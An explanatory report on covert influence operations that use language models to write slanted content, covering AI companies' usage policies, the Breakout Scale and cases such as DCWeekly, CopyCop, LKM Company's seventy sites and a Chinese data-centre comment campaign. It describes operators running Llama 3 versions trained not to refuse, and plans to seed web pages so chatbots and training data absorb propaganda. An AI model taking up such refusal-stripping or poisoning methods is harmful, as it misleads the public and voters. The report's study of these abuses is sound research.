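# Influence operations that use language models to write slanted content within the rules

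## What an influence operation is and which rules it breaks

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, parties and hired firms ran such campaigns through newspapers and radio long before the internet. On social media, operators usually publish through personas, which are invented people with names, photographs and biographies. Since about 2023 operators have also used language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that write and rewrite text on request. The companies that make these models ban the accounts they catch and describe some of the cases in public takedown reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives the company's own count as more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking as well as political campaigns.

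Much of the text these operators request is ordinary, such as a short comment about energy prices, a news story retold with a different emphasis, or an opinion piece on tariffs. Someone with no hidden employer could request and publish the same text. A campaign can therefore break the rules even if no sentence in it does. Using one word, such as "disinformation", for both the sentences and the campaign tends to obscure this difference.

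### Covert persuasion and its open neighbours

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, defined influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse with "intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence", typically while concealing origin, sponsorship or coordination. It gives the example of a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of one country and all push the same political view over a week. Nobody holds the opinions these accounts express, and nothing visible to readers shows who arranged them.

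Some researchers leave concealment out of the definition. Yadav, Riedl and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?*, use the term for any organised attempt to move an audience towards an aim, including a fast-food billboard or a polio vaccination drive. They judge whether a campaign is malign by how open it is about its origins, how good its information is, and what it asks people to do. A campaign must pass on all three, so true information from a disguised source still fails. In one of their cases, the American military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers after the 2003 invasion to run stories that American troops had written. Even if every fact in those stories was right, the campaign would fail on openness, because Iraqi readers did not know that a party to the war was addressing them.

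On the narrower definition, a pressure group that signs its leaflets is engaged in advocacy, however slanted the leaflets are. An advertisement that names its buyer is not an influence operation either, nor is a state broadcaster that appears under its own name. Camille François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) recounts that in August 2019, after Chinese state media had bought advertisements attacking the Hong Kong protests, Twitter stopped state-controlled outlets from advertising but let them keep ordinary accounts. The paper contrasts such outlets with Baltnews, a network of apparently independent news sites that the Kremlin controlled. A state broadcaster is running an influence operation when it distributes its material through fronts like these.

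Slanted content favours one side by selection, framing or emphasis, whether or not it contains a false statement. Fabricated content consists of invented events, forged documents, faked audio or words falsely attributed to a real person. Content-compliant text is text that a company would allow if an ordinary user asked for it and published it under their own name. Most slanted content is content-compliant, but a slanted article that gives a false polling date is not. Fabricated content is generally not compliant unless the author labels it as satire or fiction.

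### Actor, behaviour and content

François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, divided the possible targets of a rule into manipulative actors (A), deceptive behaviour (B) and harmful content (C).

A rule about actors bans particular people or organisations regardless of what they post, as platforms do with listed terrorist groups. François noted in 2019 that no major platform's terms expressly barred governments from running covert influence campaigns. A rule about behaviour bans techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts, paid engagement and offices full of hired commenters. California's bot law is a rule of this type. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to win a sale or a vote, but someone who discloses the bot is not liable. A rule about content bans particular messages, as the picture-sharing site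 Pinterest does with false cures.

In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines "based on their behavior, not the content they posted", so it did not have to decide which posts were bad enough to act on. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs in the material, so Facebook could also have acted against some of it on content grounds. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed a fourth letter, for distribution.

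François also pointed out that some of the three targets are easier to see than others. Anyone can read a post and judge it, which probably explains why governments turn to content rules first. Platforms hold most of the evidence about actors and behaviour, and AI companies now hold some too. Anthropic can see an operator using Claude to choose targets and draft material before anything is public, but it cannot follow the campaign once the text leaves Claude.

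### What the AI companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services to "manipulate or deceive people". Under that heading, they list "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and, separately, "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and speeches that a person will deliver, but they may not mass-produce posts or emails with it, even if a human checks each one. The page also bans fake comments, fake voter letters and "other astroturfed activity", meaning activity that imitates grassroots support. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*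 (2026) adds a ban on "deception about the origin of AI-generated content".

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* addresses covert campaigns most directly in a section headed "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". Users may not run fake personas, accounts or media outlets to mislead people about their origin or about "how widely a view is held". They may not "intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages meant to influence the public or officials, or spread content through seemingly independent outlets "to hide that it comes from a common source". These rules apply whether or not the message is false, and they also cover building the software for such a campaign and selling the service.

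Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention influence operations by name. It forbids "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions", impersonation, and deceiving people by presenting a model's output as "created solely by a human". These rules cover an invented citizen. They apply less clearly to a real person who secretly takes payment to post machine-written text and makes no claim about who wrote it. Google would have to treat that as one of the "other deceptive actions".

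All three companies therefore prohibit the covert campaign whatever its text contains. The operation is never "policy-compliant", though the term can describe a piece of text or a single request seen on its own. Strictly, even that request is a violation when an operator makes it, because the policies govern use; it is compliant only in the sense that the same words from another user would be. In its 2025 report, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on context. The company therefore looks at patterns of behaviour across an account instead of judging isolated exchanges.

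### One sentence, three kinds of speaker

The sentence "New data centres have pushed up the price of power capacity in this region, and households pay part of that through their bills" is one-sided even if it is true. It leaves out the other reasons why bills rise and the taxes that data centres pay.

A resident who asks a language model to tidy the sentence and posts it under her own name breaks no rule at any of the three companies. Anthropic bans "deceptive or misleading information", but extending that ban to selective truth would outlaw most opinion columns, and Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* counts "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests in its tests. She would break Google's rules only if she tried to deceive people by claiming that no machine had helped her.

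A lobby group then posts the sentence under its own logo, with its funders listed on its website. Neither Google's policy nor Anthropic's current one prohibits this. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) reported an earlier, outright ban on campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its policies ban "lobbying" but its help page defines campaigning and not lobbying. An employee who drafts a talking point for a speech appears to be within the rules. But if a measure on data centres is on the ballot and the group generates hundreds of versions for different voters, it breaks OpenAI's rules even though it has signed every one, because those rules are not limited to covert campaigns.

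Now an operator posts the sentence through fifty invented residents. This breaks Anthropic's policy because the fake personas mislead people about how widely a view is held and conceal the sponsor. It also counts as deceit under OpenAI's policies and as a deceptive action under Google's. Social media companies prohibit it as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning fake accounts that work together to mislead people about who is speaking. Yet each of the fifty posts matches the real resident's word for word, so a reviewer who saw only one of them would have no reason to object. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar case, in which accounts probably run from China posed as Americans and complained about data centres and electricity costs alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest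 grade on a scale that most takedown reports now use.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, a long-time investigator of influence operations, published the Breakout Scale in 2020 and explained it in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2022). The scale grades an operation by how many communities see its content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The upper grades depend on who picks up the content.

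| Category | What it takes | Nimmo's example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One platform, one community | Automated Twitter accounts that repost only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without spreading beyond the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 sites and forums, mostly to silence |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to share it in late 2020 |
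| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Politicians or other celebrities amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | It causes a direct effect on policy, diplomacy or events, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

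Audience size alone does not raise the grade. A partisan page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts never spread beyond people who already share its views. The same organisation can also receive different grades at different times. One Spamouflage video in 2020 circulated only among accounts with cartoon cats for profile pictures (Category Two), while Venezuela's foreign minister shared another with 1.7 million followers (Category Five).

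Nimmo cautions that the scale measures only potential impact, so high exposure is not evidence that an operation succeeded. Low exposure is good evidence of failure, because an operation cannot persuade people who never see it. The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns meant to go viral but misses those that do not need wide exposure. Its example is a commercial service that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, whose fake personas promoted clients' political narratives. Anthropic called at the time for measures based on relationships and community membership. A persona that spends months befriending forty people in a local group would score very low on the scale, whatever it achieved.

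### Three senses of "main"

In January 2023, a year before OpenAI's first threat report, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory tried to predict how language models would change influence operations. Their paper, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), arranged the predictions under François's headings. They expected cheaper writing to bring in more actors, including propagandists for hire. Behaviour would change as campaigns grew easier to scale and chatbots made one-to-one persuasion affordable. Content would become more fluent and varied, and so harder to catch than the copied-and-pasted messages of earlier campaigns.

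That forecast was about what would get easier. It does not show whether slanted text that follows content rules has become the main form of misuse. The answer depends on whether one measures misuse by the number of operations, their reach or their effect on opinion.

The simplest approach is to count the operations described in takedown reports. These reports include only the operators whom a company caught and chose to write about. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so its maker cannot see what an operator does with it.

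Ranking by reach can give a different result from ranking by number. One forged letter that a party leader quotes on television reaches more people than forty networks of slanted comments that nobody reads. In the nine cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that reach was widest where state media distributed it.

Effect is the hardest to establish. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact* compares six frameworks and finds that most do not clearly separate potential impact, which analysts infer from views and shares, from effective impact, meaning changes in what people think or do. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which requires a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. Almost no takedown report can meet it,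 because an investigator who finds a network has no comparable public that was not exposed to it. Yadav and colleagues could not say whether the invasion of Iraq would have gone ahead without the campaign to sell the war, even though a government was behind the campaign and years of inquiries followed. For an operation with a few hundred fake commenters, controlled experiments on persuasion are a better guide to effect than the record of the operation.

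## Real news rewritten with a slant: a French agency's seventy sites and DCWeekly

From September 2023, the operators of DCWeekly, a covert Russian-linked news site, used a language model to rewrite real news stories with a slant and published them under the names of invented reporters. A French advertising agency later did much the same on about seventy sites at once, and DCWeekly's successor network has done it on several hundred. For DCWeekly, researchers have a near-complete record of what the site published and an experiment on how readers responded.

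### From a real article to a signed story

After DCWeekly began to use a language model, most of its stories came from Fox News and Russian state media, and the model helped select them. Some published articles still contained the model's notes, which show that it scored source stories for importance. A Fox News report on alleged abuses at the American tax authority received 75, as did a story about a threat to police officers. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, presume that the stories with the highest scores went on to the next stage.

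The operator then gives the model the article and instructions about language, audience and side. For example, the notes in DCWeekly's articles include references to a context that favours Republicans and Donald Trump, and to a cynical tone about NATO. The rewritten stories kept the facts, people and quotations of the originals. Because the changes were mainly in emphasis and tone, most of these articles would count as slanted rather than fabricated content. The wording also changed, so searching for a sentence from a rewritten story no longer led to the source.

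*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest known set of instructions, a ten-point checklist found in an article on a French site from the successor network. The checklist included the model's report on its own compliance. The model had to isolate the text of the source article, rewrite it in French, and change the wording while keeping the essence and the characters. It also had to remove references to other media and add nobody whom the original did not mention. The remaining points were political instructions to condemn Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the original raised them, and write positively about Vladimir Putin. The source article was about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The model's report marked the point about the French economy as not applicable, but stated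 that the rewrite included some criticism of the global economy's effect on France.

Every request to the model in the French agency's operation specified a fixed data structure and ready-made web formatting, so that software could publish the article without human help. Each request also set an exact length and called for three or four links to other pages on the same site. According to Anthropic, the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings.

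The operators then publish the story under an invented reporter's name. One of DCWeekly's was "Jessica Devlin", whose biography called her a "distinguished and highly acclaimed journalist", according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Operators can also create these profiles in bulk. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2024) counted more than 1,000 author profiles on 120 sites belonging to DCWeekly's successor. Finally, the operators post links to the story from social media accounts they control or through influencers who work with them.

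### LKM Company's network

Anthropic traced the French network, which it labels GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. The agency's operators registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and gave each of the roughly 70 sites a matching account on X. More than 250 other accounts, most created in June and July 2025, commented on the posts and shared them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles, an average of nearly 130 per site, in about 20 languages. They mainly targeted the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

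According to Anthropic, the operators repeatedly used three tactics. They had the model rewrite the same story with opposite ideological slants for different audiences, added a political angle to stories that had none, and moved stories into unrelated parts of the world without their original context.

Suppose a regional newspaper reports that a city will close two swimming pools to save money. One site could blame a wasteful council, and a second could blame cuts to public services. A third, on another continent, could present the closures as a sign that Europe can no longer pay its bills. All three versions could be free of false statements. A columnist could honestly hold either of the first two views, but an agency that publishes both holds neither, and its readers are wrong to think they are reading a local newsroom's judgement. The overseas version is probably the most misleading, since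 its readers know least about the city and are least likely to check.

Anthropic says the operators also used Claude to write "completely original articles" for the sites, and it describes the network as distributing fabricated news stories. Original articles aren't necessarily false, but Anthropic doesn't say how many articles were rewritten, how many were original and how many were untrue. The total of 8,913 is therefore an upper limit on the amount of slanted but accurate text, and the real figure could be much lower.

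It is also unclear who paid. Anthropic classes the network as influence for hire because the sites took different political sides in different places. The best clue to a customer is a group of 318 articles about the Congo, under 4 per cent of the total, which generally supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic thinks one or more customers with a stake in that conflict may have been involved, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government directed the work. With no customer identified, the main reason to think the sites' politics followed payment is that their slant was inconsistent. An agency that wanted search traffic for itself might also have told each audience what it liked to hear, although that would not explain the attention to the Congo.

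Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the articles circulated only on the network's own sites and accounts. Fake personas contributed to the success of its Congo page, the most shared in the network. In the first weeks, most of the personas following the network's X accounts had ties to the Congo. Anthropic banned the operators before they had built a real audience, after signs such as nearly identical articles appearing on several sites within three minutes.

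At least one other commercial operator has built a similar system. An Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used a model to rewrite articles for a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse". It also used Claude to produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician, so customers could buy both slanted and fabricated content from it.

### DCWeekly before and after it adopted a model

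LKM Company seems to have used a model from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare its output with. DCWeekly published for more than two years before it adopted one. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed the site, which claimed to be based in Washington, as part of a Russian operation. Wack and colleagues had already downloaded almost every post on it. They analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

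Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied every story word for word from a handful of sites, mainly the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and did little more than replace the source's name with their own. From that date the wording was new, but the stories still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day with the same pictures. One article from the first day carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

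The switch let the researchers compare the same outlet with and without a model. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, which would have made any later rise look bigger, so they used the busier months before the drop as their baseline.

| Measure | Before the model | After the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per day, relative to the busier earlier months | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic diversity (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
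| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for American domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The diversity figures come from a statistical model that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates each topic's share of each article. If those shares are p₁ to p₂₈, the article's entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when an article covers only one topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The researchers averaged entropy over all articles in each period, and the average was higher in the later period for every number of topics they tried.

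They conclude that the site covered a wider range of subjects, but this average measures how many topics a typical article mixes. A site could publish on every subject and still score low if each article kept to one. The change in sources supports the conclusion better. When the site could only copy articles, it had to find ones that already had the right slant, which limited it to a few partisan outlets. With a model, the operators could add the slant to a neutral report or a Russian one.

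The last four rows of the table compare June with October 2023. A second language model judged how strongly each article supported a statement such as "The text mentions guns." Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which by itself would have led to more articles about weapons and foreign news. The increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. They could not tell whether the operators intended this change of subject or whether it was an accidental effect of the new method. They also could not rule out that the operators had changed something else in September, such as the number of staff, which would also have affected output.

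### How readers judged the rewritten articles

More articles would not help the operators much if readers found them less convincing, so Wack and colleagues compared readers' reactions in a preregistered survey, recording their plan before collecting any data. They drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and reproduced them as they had looked on the site. They recruited 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and party, and kept 880 for the analysis. Each participant rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

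People who read an article from either period agreed with its claims much more than people who had not read it. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive than the rewritten ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513), a gap that chance could easily produce. The use of a model did not make people less willing to share the articles.

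Writers at places like The Gateway Pundit and RT wrote the earlier articles, so the survey compared machine-written propaganda with human-written propaganda. The model roughly matched people who write partisan copy for a living, while the site put out more than twice as much. No group in the survey read the original Fox News story, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the slant the model added from the effect of the facts already in the story. It covered one war and twenty articles, and its participants had agreed to read what they were given, while DCWeekly's operators still had to get people to visit the site.

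### Ordinary stories as cover for invented ones

Wack and colleagues think that DCWeekly's thousands of rewritten news articles served mainly as a backdrop for more than a dozen completely fictional stories, most of them about corruption in Ukraine. In one, the United States had bought Zelensky a mansion in Florida. In another, Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Members of the US Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated the yacht story.

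A reader who follows a link to the yacht story and looks around the site finds a list of staff and hundreds of recent articles about real events, written with a consistent political outlook. A fake exclusive looks much more plausible there than on a site with no other content. The successor network's American sites added sections on entertainment, lifestyle and technology, which had no political purpose of their own.

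Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes how the operators register domains in batches and leave them dormant, or let them fill up with rewritten news, until they need somewhere to publish an invented story. Of 35 American sites they registered on 29 January 2025, the company found only six that had carried planted stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published only recycled news.

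Running many sites also lets the operators fake confirmation. In March 2025 one site accused Zelensky of paying journalists to attack Trump, citing a document on Ukrainian presidential letterhead that was almost certainly forged. Two of the American sites then carried the same article. In June a site posing as Armenia's Green Party accused a French nuclear company of planning to bury waste in an Armenian national park. Its link to "French media reports" led to another site in the same network.

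It is uncertain how much the cover of rewritten news helps the planted stories. Neither Wack and colleagues nor Recorded Future compared a planted story on a well-stocked site with the same story on a bare one. Influencers with large followings spread many of these stories, and most people who see a post never open the link. The operators seem to have thought the cover worth having, because they set up several more sites of the same design within months of DCWeekly's exposure. But rewriting is so cheap that they might have continued even if it helped only a little.

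### CopyCop, the successor network

In March 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Clemson's researchers had connected DCWeekly to new sites imitating defunct American news publications. That May, Recorded Future (2024) described the network, which it calls CopyCop. Other researchers often use the name Storm-1516, either for this network or for the wider Russian operation that also produces the fake videos and documents. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016, very likely runs the sites. Recorded Future says he has support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank.

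By September 2025, Recorded Future had counted at least 300 new sites in the network that year, including 94 aimed at Germany's federal election and 141 posing as French news outlets. A group of sites pretending to be a fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, none of which the network had used before.

By then the operators had also changed models. DCWeekly's leftover notes suggested that it used OpenAI, but CopyCop now very likely uses its own servers to run versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, that other developers had trained not to refuse requests. The GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that there was no good model for amplifying Russian news because Western ones were biased. He said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to retrain one. AI companies' takedown reports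 are likely to miss an operation that runs its own model.

The change caused problems for the operators. Removing refusals can make a model worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future found more signs of this in the published articles. Several included the model's questions about what the operator wanted or its apologies for being unable to visit websites. Icard and colleagues found such traces on 50 of the 84 French sites they examined. They flagged 238 of the 2,646 articles in one collection, about 9 per cent, but they used another language model to do the flagging and nobody checked its accuracy against human readers. When they tested which models might have written the articles, the results fitted Llama 3, but they fitted models from the French company Mistral at least as well.

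Icard and colleagues also compared the CopyCop articles with 2,385 from newspapers in the Ouest-France group over the same twelve months. About 32 per cent of the newspapers' sentences contained a quotation, compared with 11 per cent of CopyCop's, as one would expect from a model instructed to remove mentions of other media. The CopyCop articles were more subjective and more negative, and grew more negative towards the end. One complained that Macron's government had worsened a critical economic situation by neglecting the theft of expensive bicycles. Newspapers and propaganda sites differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, but the differences are consistent with the ten-point checklist.

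All of the French sites in that collection have since gone offline, but the wider operation has continued. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, reports that Storm-1516 produced fake stories in the first quarter of 2026 at twice the rate of a year earlier, and that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of them. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) cites an estimate that Storm-1516's recent campaigns against Armenia were more extensive than those against any other country. Storm-1516 also tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026.

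Dougan may matter less than he once did. In November 2026 hackers published messages and files from his computers. *Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront* (Bernhard, 2026) reports that they included a reconstruction of the program he had built to mass-produce articles with AI. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) adds that the files confirm the think tank's funding. In 2022 and 2023 an associate whom earlier reports had linked to the GRU regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for the fake sites. Later messages show him short of money and quarrelling with his Russian contacts. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) describes him as largely forgotten by 2026.

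The operation may also come to need less rewritten news. In July 2025 CopyCop's operators published a false story about the sale of France's energy company on a site they had built to imitate the French public broadcaster France Télévisions. People already trust the broadcaster's name, so a page like that needs less real news around it to look credible. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian operations' use of imitated news brands against the West rose by 850 per cent in a year.

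### Whether a small readership makes the text harmless

The evidence mostly suggests that few people read slanted rewrites. LKM Company's articles drew little visible engagement, and 29 of CopyCop's 35 American sites had no known mentions on social media. Where these networks have reached large audiences, they have used invented stories. Recorded Future routinely puts CopyCop's narratives in Categories Three and Four of the Breakout Scale, with at least one precedent for Category Five. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, attributed 24 of them to Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 for RT and its sister outlet Sputnik combined. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) reports that five from November alone spread through 11,900 articles and posts.

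Most of the articles DCWeekly published were rewritten news, and the same is probably true of CopyCop, but a few dozen fabrications had far greater reach. The rewritten articles can still do harm if they help the fabrications pass as news. That effect is plausible but has not yet been measured.

A second objection is that people are no longer the only readers. Chatbots search the web and answer from the pages they find, and developers train models on text collected from websites. An article that nobody visits could reach people through either route. Dougan has said openly that he wants to influence AI models in this way. RBC-Ukraine (2026), summarising an investigation by Bloomberg, describes a Russian plan to use about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany to influence search results and train six AI platforms. Such a plan is evidence of intent but provides little evidence of results, particularly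 when contractors may be trying to impress whoever pays them.

The 2026 American midterm elections provided some evidence of results. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) described a network of fake local news sites in 14 states that researchers believed was aimed at chatbots. Two weeks later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT was using sites of this kind, whose owners remain unknown, in its answers about important House races. A voter who asked ChatGPT about a candidate could therefore receive a covert campaign's material without visiting its website. The Breakout Scale has no category for an answer given privately to one person.

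That makes low traffic weaker evidence of failure, but it does not show that the answers changed any votes, or even how many people saw them. Google's products did not promote the sites that ChatGPT picked up, so a lot may depend on how each company decides which sources its chatbot can use.

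## Short comments from invented citizens: data centres, Kenyan tariffs and a hundred moderate personas

An operator who posts short comments doesn't need a website, an invented newsroom or a search ranking, and a language model can write fifty comments at a time. Chinese operators posing as Americans used ChatGPT to complain about electricity bills. A Kenyan marketer used Claude to praise a minister, and a commercial service used Claude to run about a hundred personas with moderate opinions. Most of what these operators are known to have posted was mild, and some of it was true.

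### The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and used VPNs to disguise their location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. Between late 2025 and early 2026, according to TechSpot, they asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds.

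Many of the requests concerned capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. Customers eventually bear the cost. The people running the influence operation asked ChatGPT for comic strips about auction prices, based on a regional newspaper's reporting. They also asked for short comments that blamed data centres and AI for the rising prices and argued that ordinary households would pay. Accounts on X then posted the results next to links to real news stories.

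The underlying news was real. Several posts linked to local coverage of the 2027/2028 auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). The price reached the maximum allowed, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and PJM still secured less capacity than its reliability target required.

It is less certain that data centres raise household bills in general. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from the Electric Power Research Institute that used American data from 2015 to 2024. It found that each doubling of data centre capacity lowered average retail electricity prices by 3.5 per cent, largely through economies of scale. That doesn't refute the posts, because the paper's data end in 2024 and the auction sets prices for 2027 and 2028. But like many real letters to local newspapers, the posts were arguably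 true and one-sided, because they didn't mention that data centres can also lower prices.

The deception was about who was speaking, since the supposed Americans probably worked for a contractor to Chinese governments.

The same operators also targeted Chinese dissidents abroad. They asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. OpenAI mentions no refusal of the requests about data centres. Elsewhere in the campaign, the operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked for messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer, now living in America, to talk about the country's failings.

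Some of their other requests were far more incriminating than the comments. They asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, one of which described a plan to build trustworthy-looking Facebook accounts from everyday posts, keep backups, and separate the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

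### The "Tech and Tariffs" cluster

OpenAI's report covers a second group of accounts, also probably Chinese, whose operators wanted comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not China or Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform on instruction. The vocabulary of the prompts suggested a connection to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

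A cartoon of Trump swinging a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" would be unremarkable in a newspaper, but a platform could remove some of this group's other output for its content, whoever posted it. The operators generated large batches of comments and articles, mostly on other topics, which included harassment of dissidents and antisemitic tropes such as the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion".

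The group also had links to a set of X accounts that, from late 2025, posted variations on a story that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data and their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the claims were entirely false. None of these posts appeared to contain text from its models, but the accounts repeatedly shared and interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

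A moderator could therefore have removed plenty of the "Tech and Tariffs" output on content grounds, but almost none of the data centre posts.

### Ninety posts from January

OpenAI found no meaningful spread of the data centre campaign's material beyond the operation's own activity, and little or no visible engagement with most of the posts from "Tech and Tariffs". Its written report rates only "Tech and Tariffs" on the Breakout Scale, placing it in Category One. CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 1 and 2, but doesn't specify which campaign received which rating.

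In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Clemson University centre that helped expose DCWeekly, searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to Stan, he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Linvill told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers".

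OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so X was probably announcing part of a campaign that was already publicly known. Linvill searched for one hashtag and could have missed other posts. Still, 90 posts is very few, and X's announcement had 3.2 million views by the time Stan wrote about it.

American opinion did turn against data centres that year. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) cites a University of Pennsylvania survey from August in which 61 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. The posts Linvill found came before that rise, but they can hardly have caused it, because nobody saw them.

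### OpenAI's interest in the subject

OpenAI, which needs data centres, publicly reported that some of the people complaining about them were Chinese operators in disguise. Several journalists pointed out the conflict of interest. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient and argued that presenting domestic opposition as partly foreign served the company's agenda. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* similarly argued that developers in general could present continued building as a patriotic duty if they could blame the resistance on foreign misinformation.

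The report came out during a campaign to blame foreign influence for opposition to data centres. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes how, days earlier, industry groups had blamed China and its allies for a wave of hostile posts, and critics of data centres had replied that China was a bogeyman. Republicans on a House committee had asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign influence. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributing some of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money".

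Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, who wrote the report, answered this at the press briefing. According to CyberScoop, he said that the debate had already existed, that there was no sign the operation had succeeded, and that many people on both sides sincerely held reasonable views. He objected to a covert foreign operation "posing as Americans to try to shape" the debate. CyberScoop, which noted that OpenAI was not a neutral party, added that the report did not claim foreign propaganda was driving the opposition.

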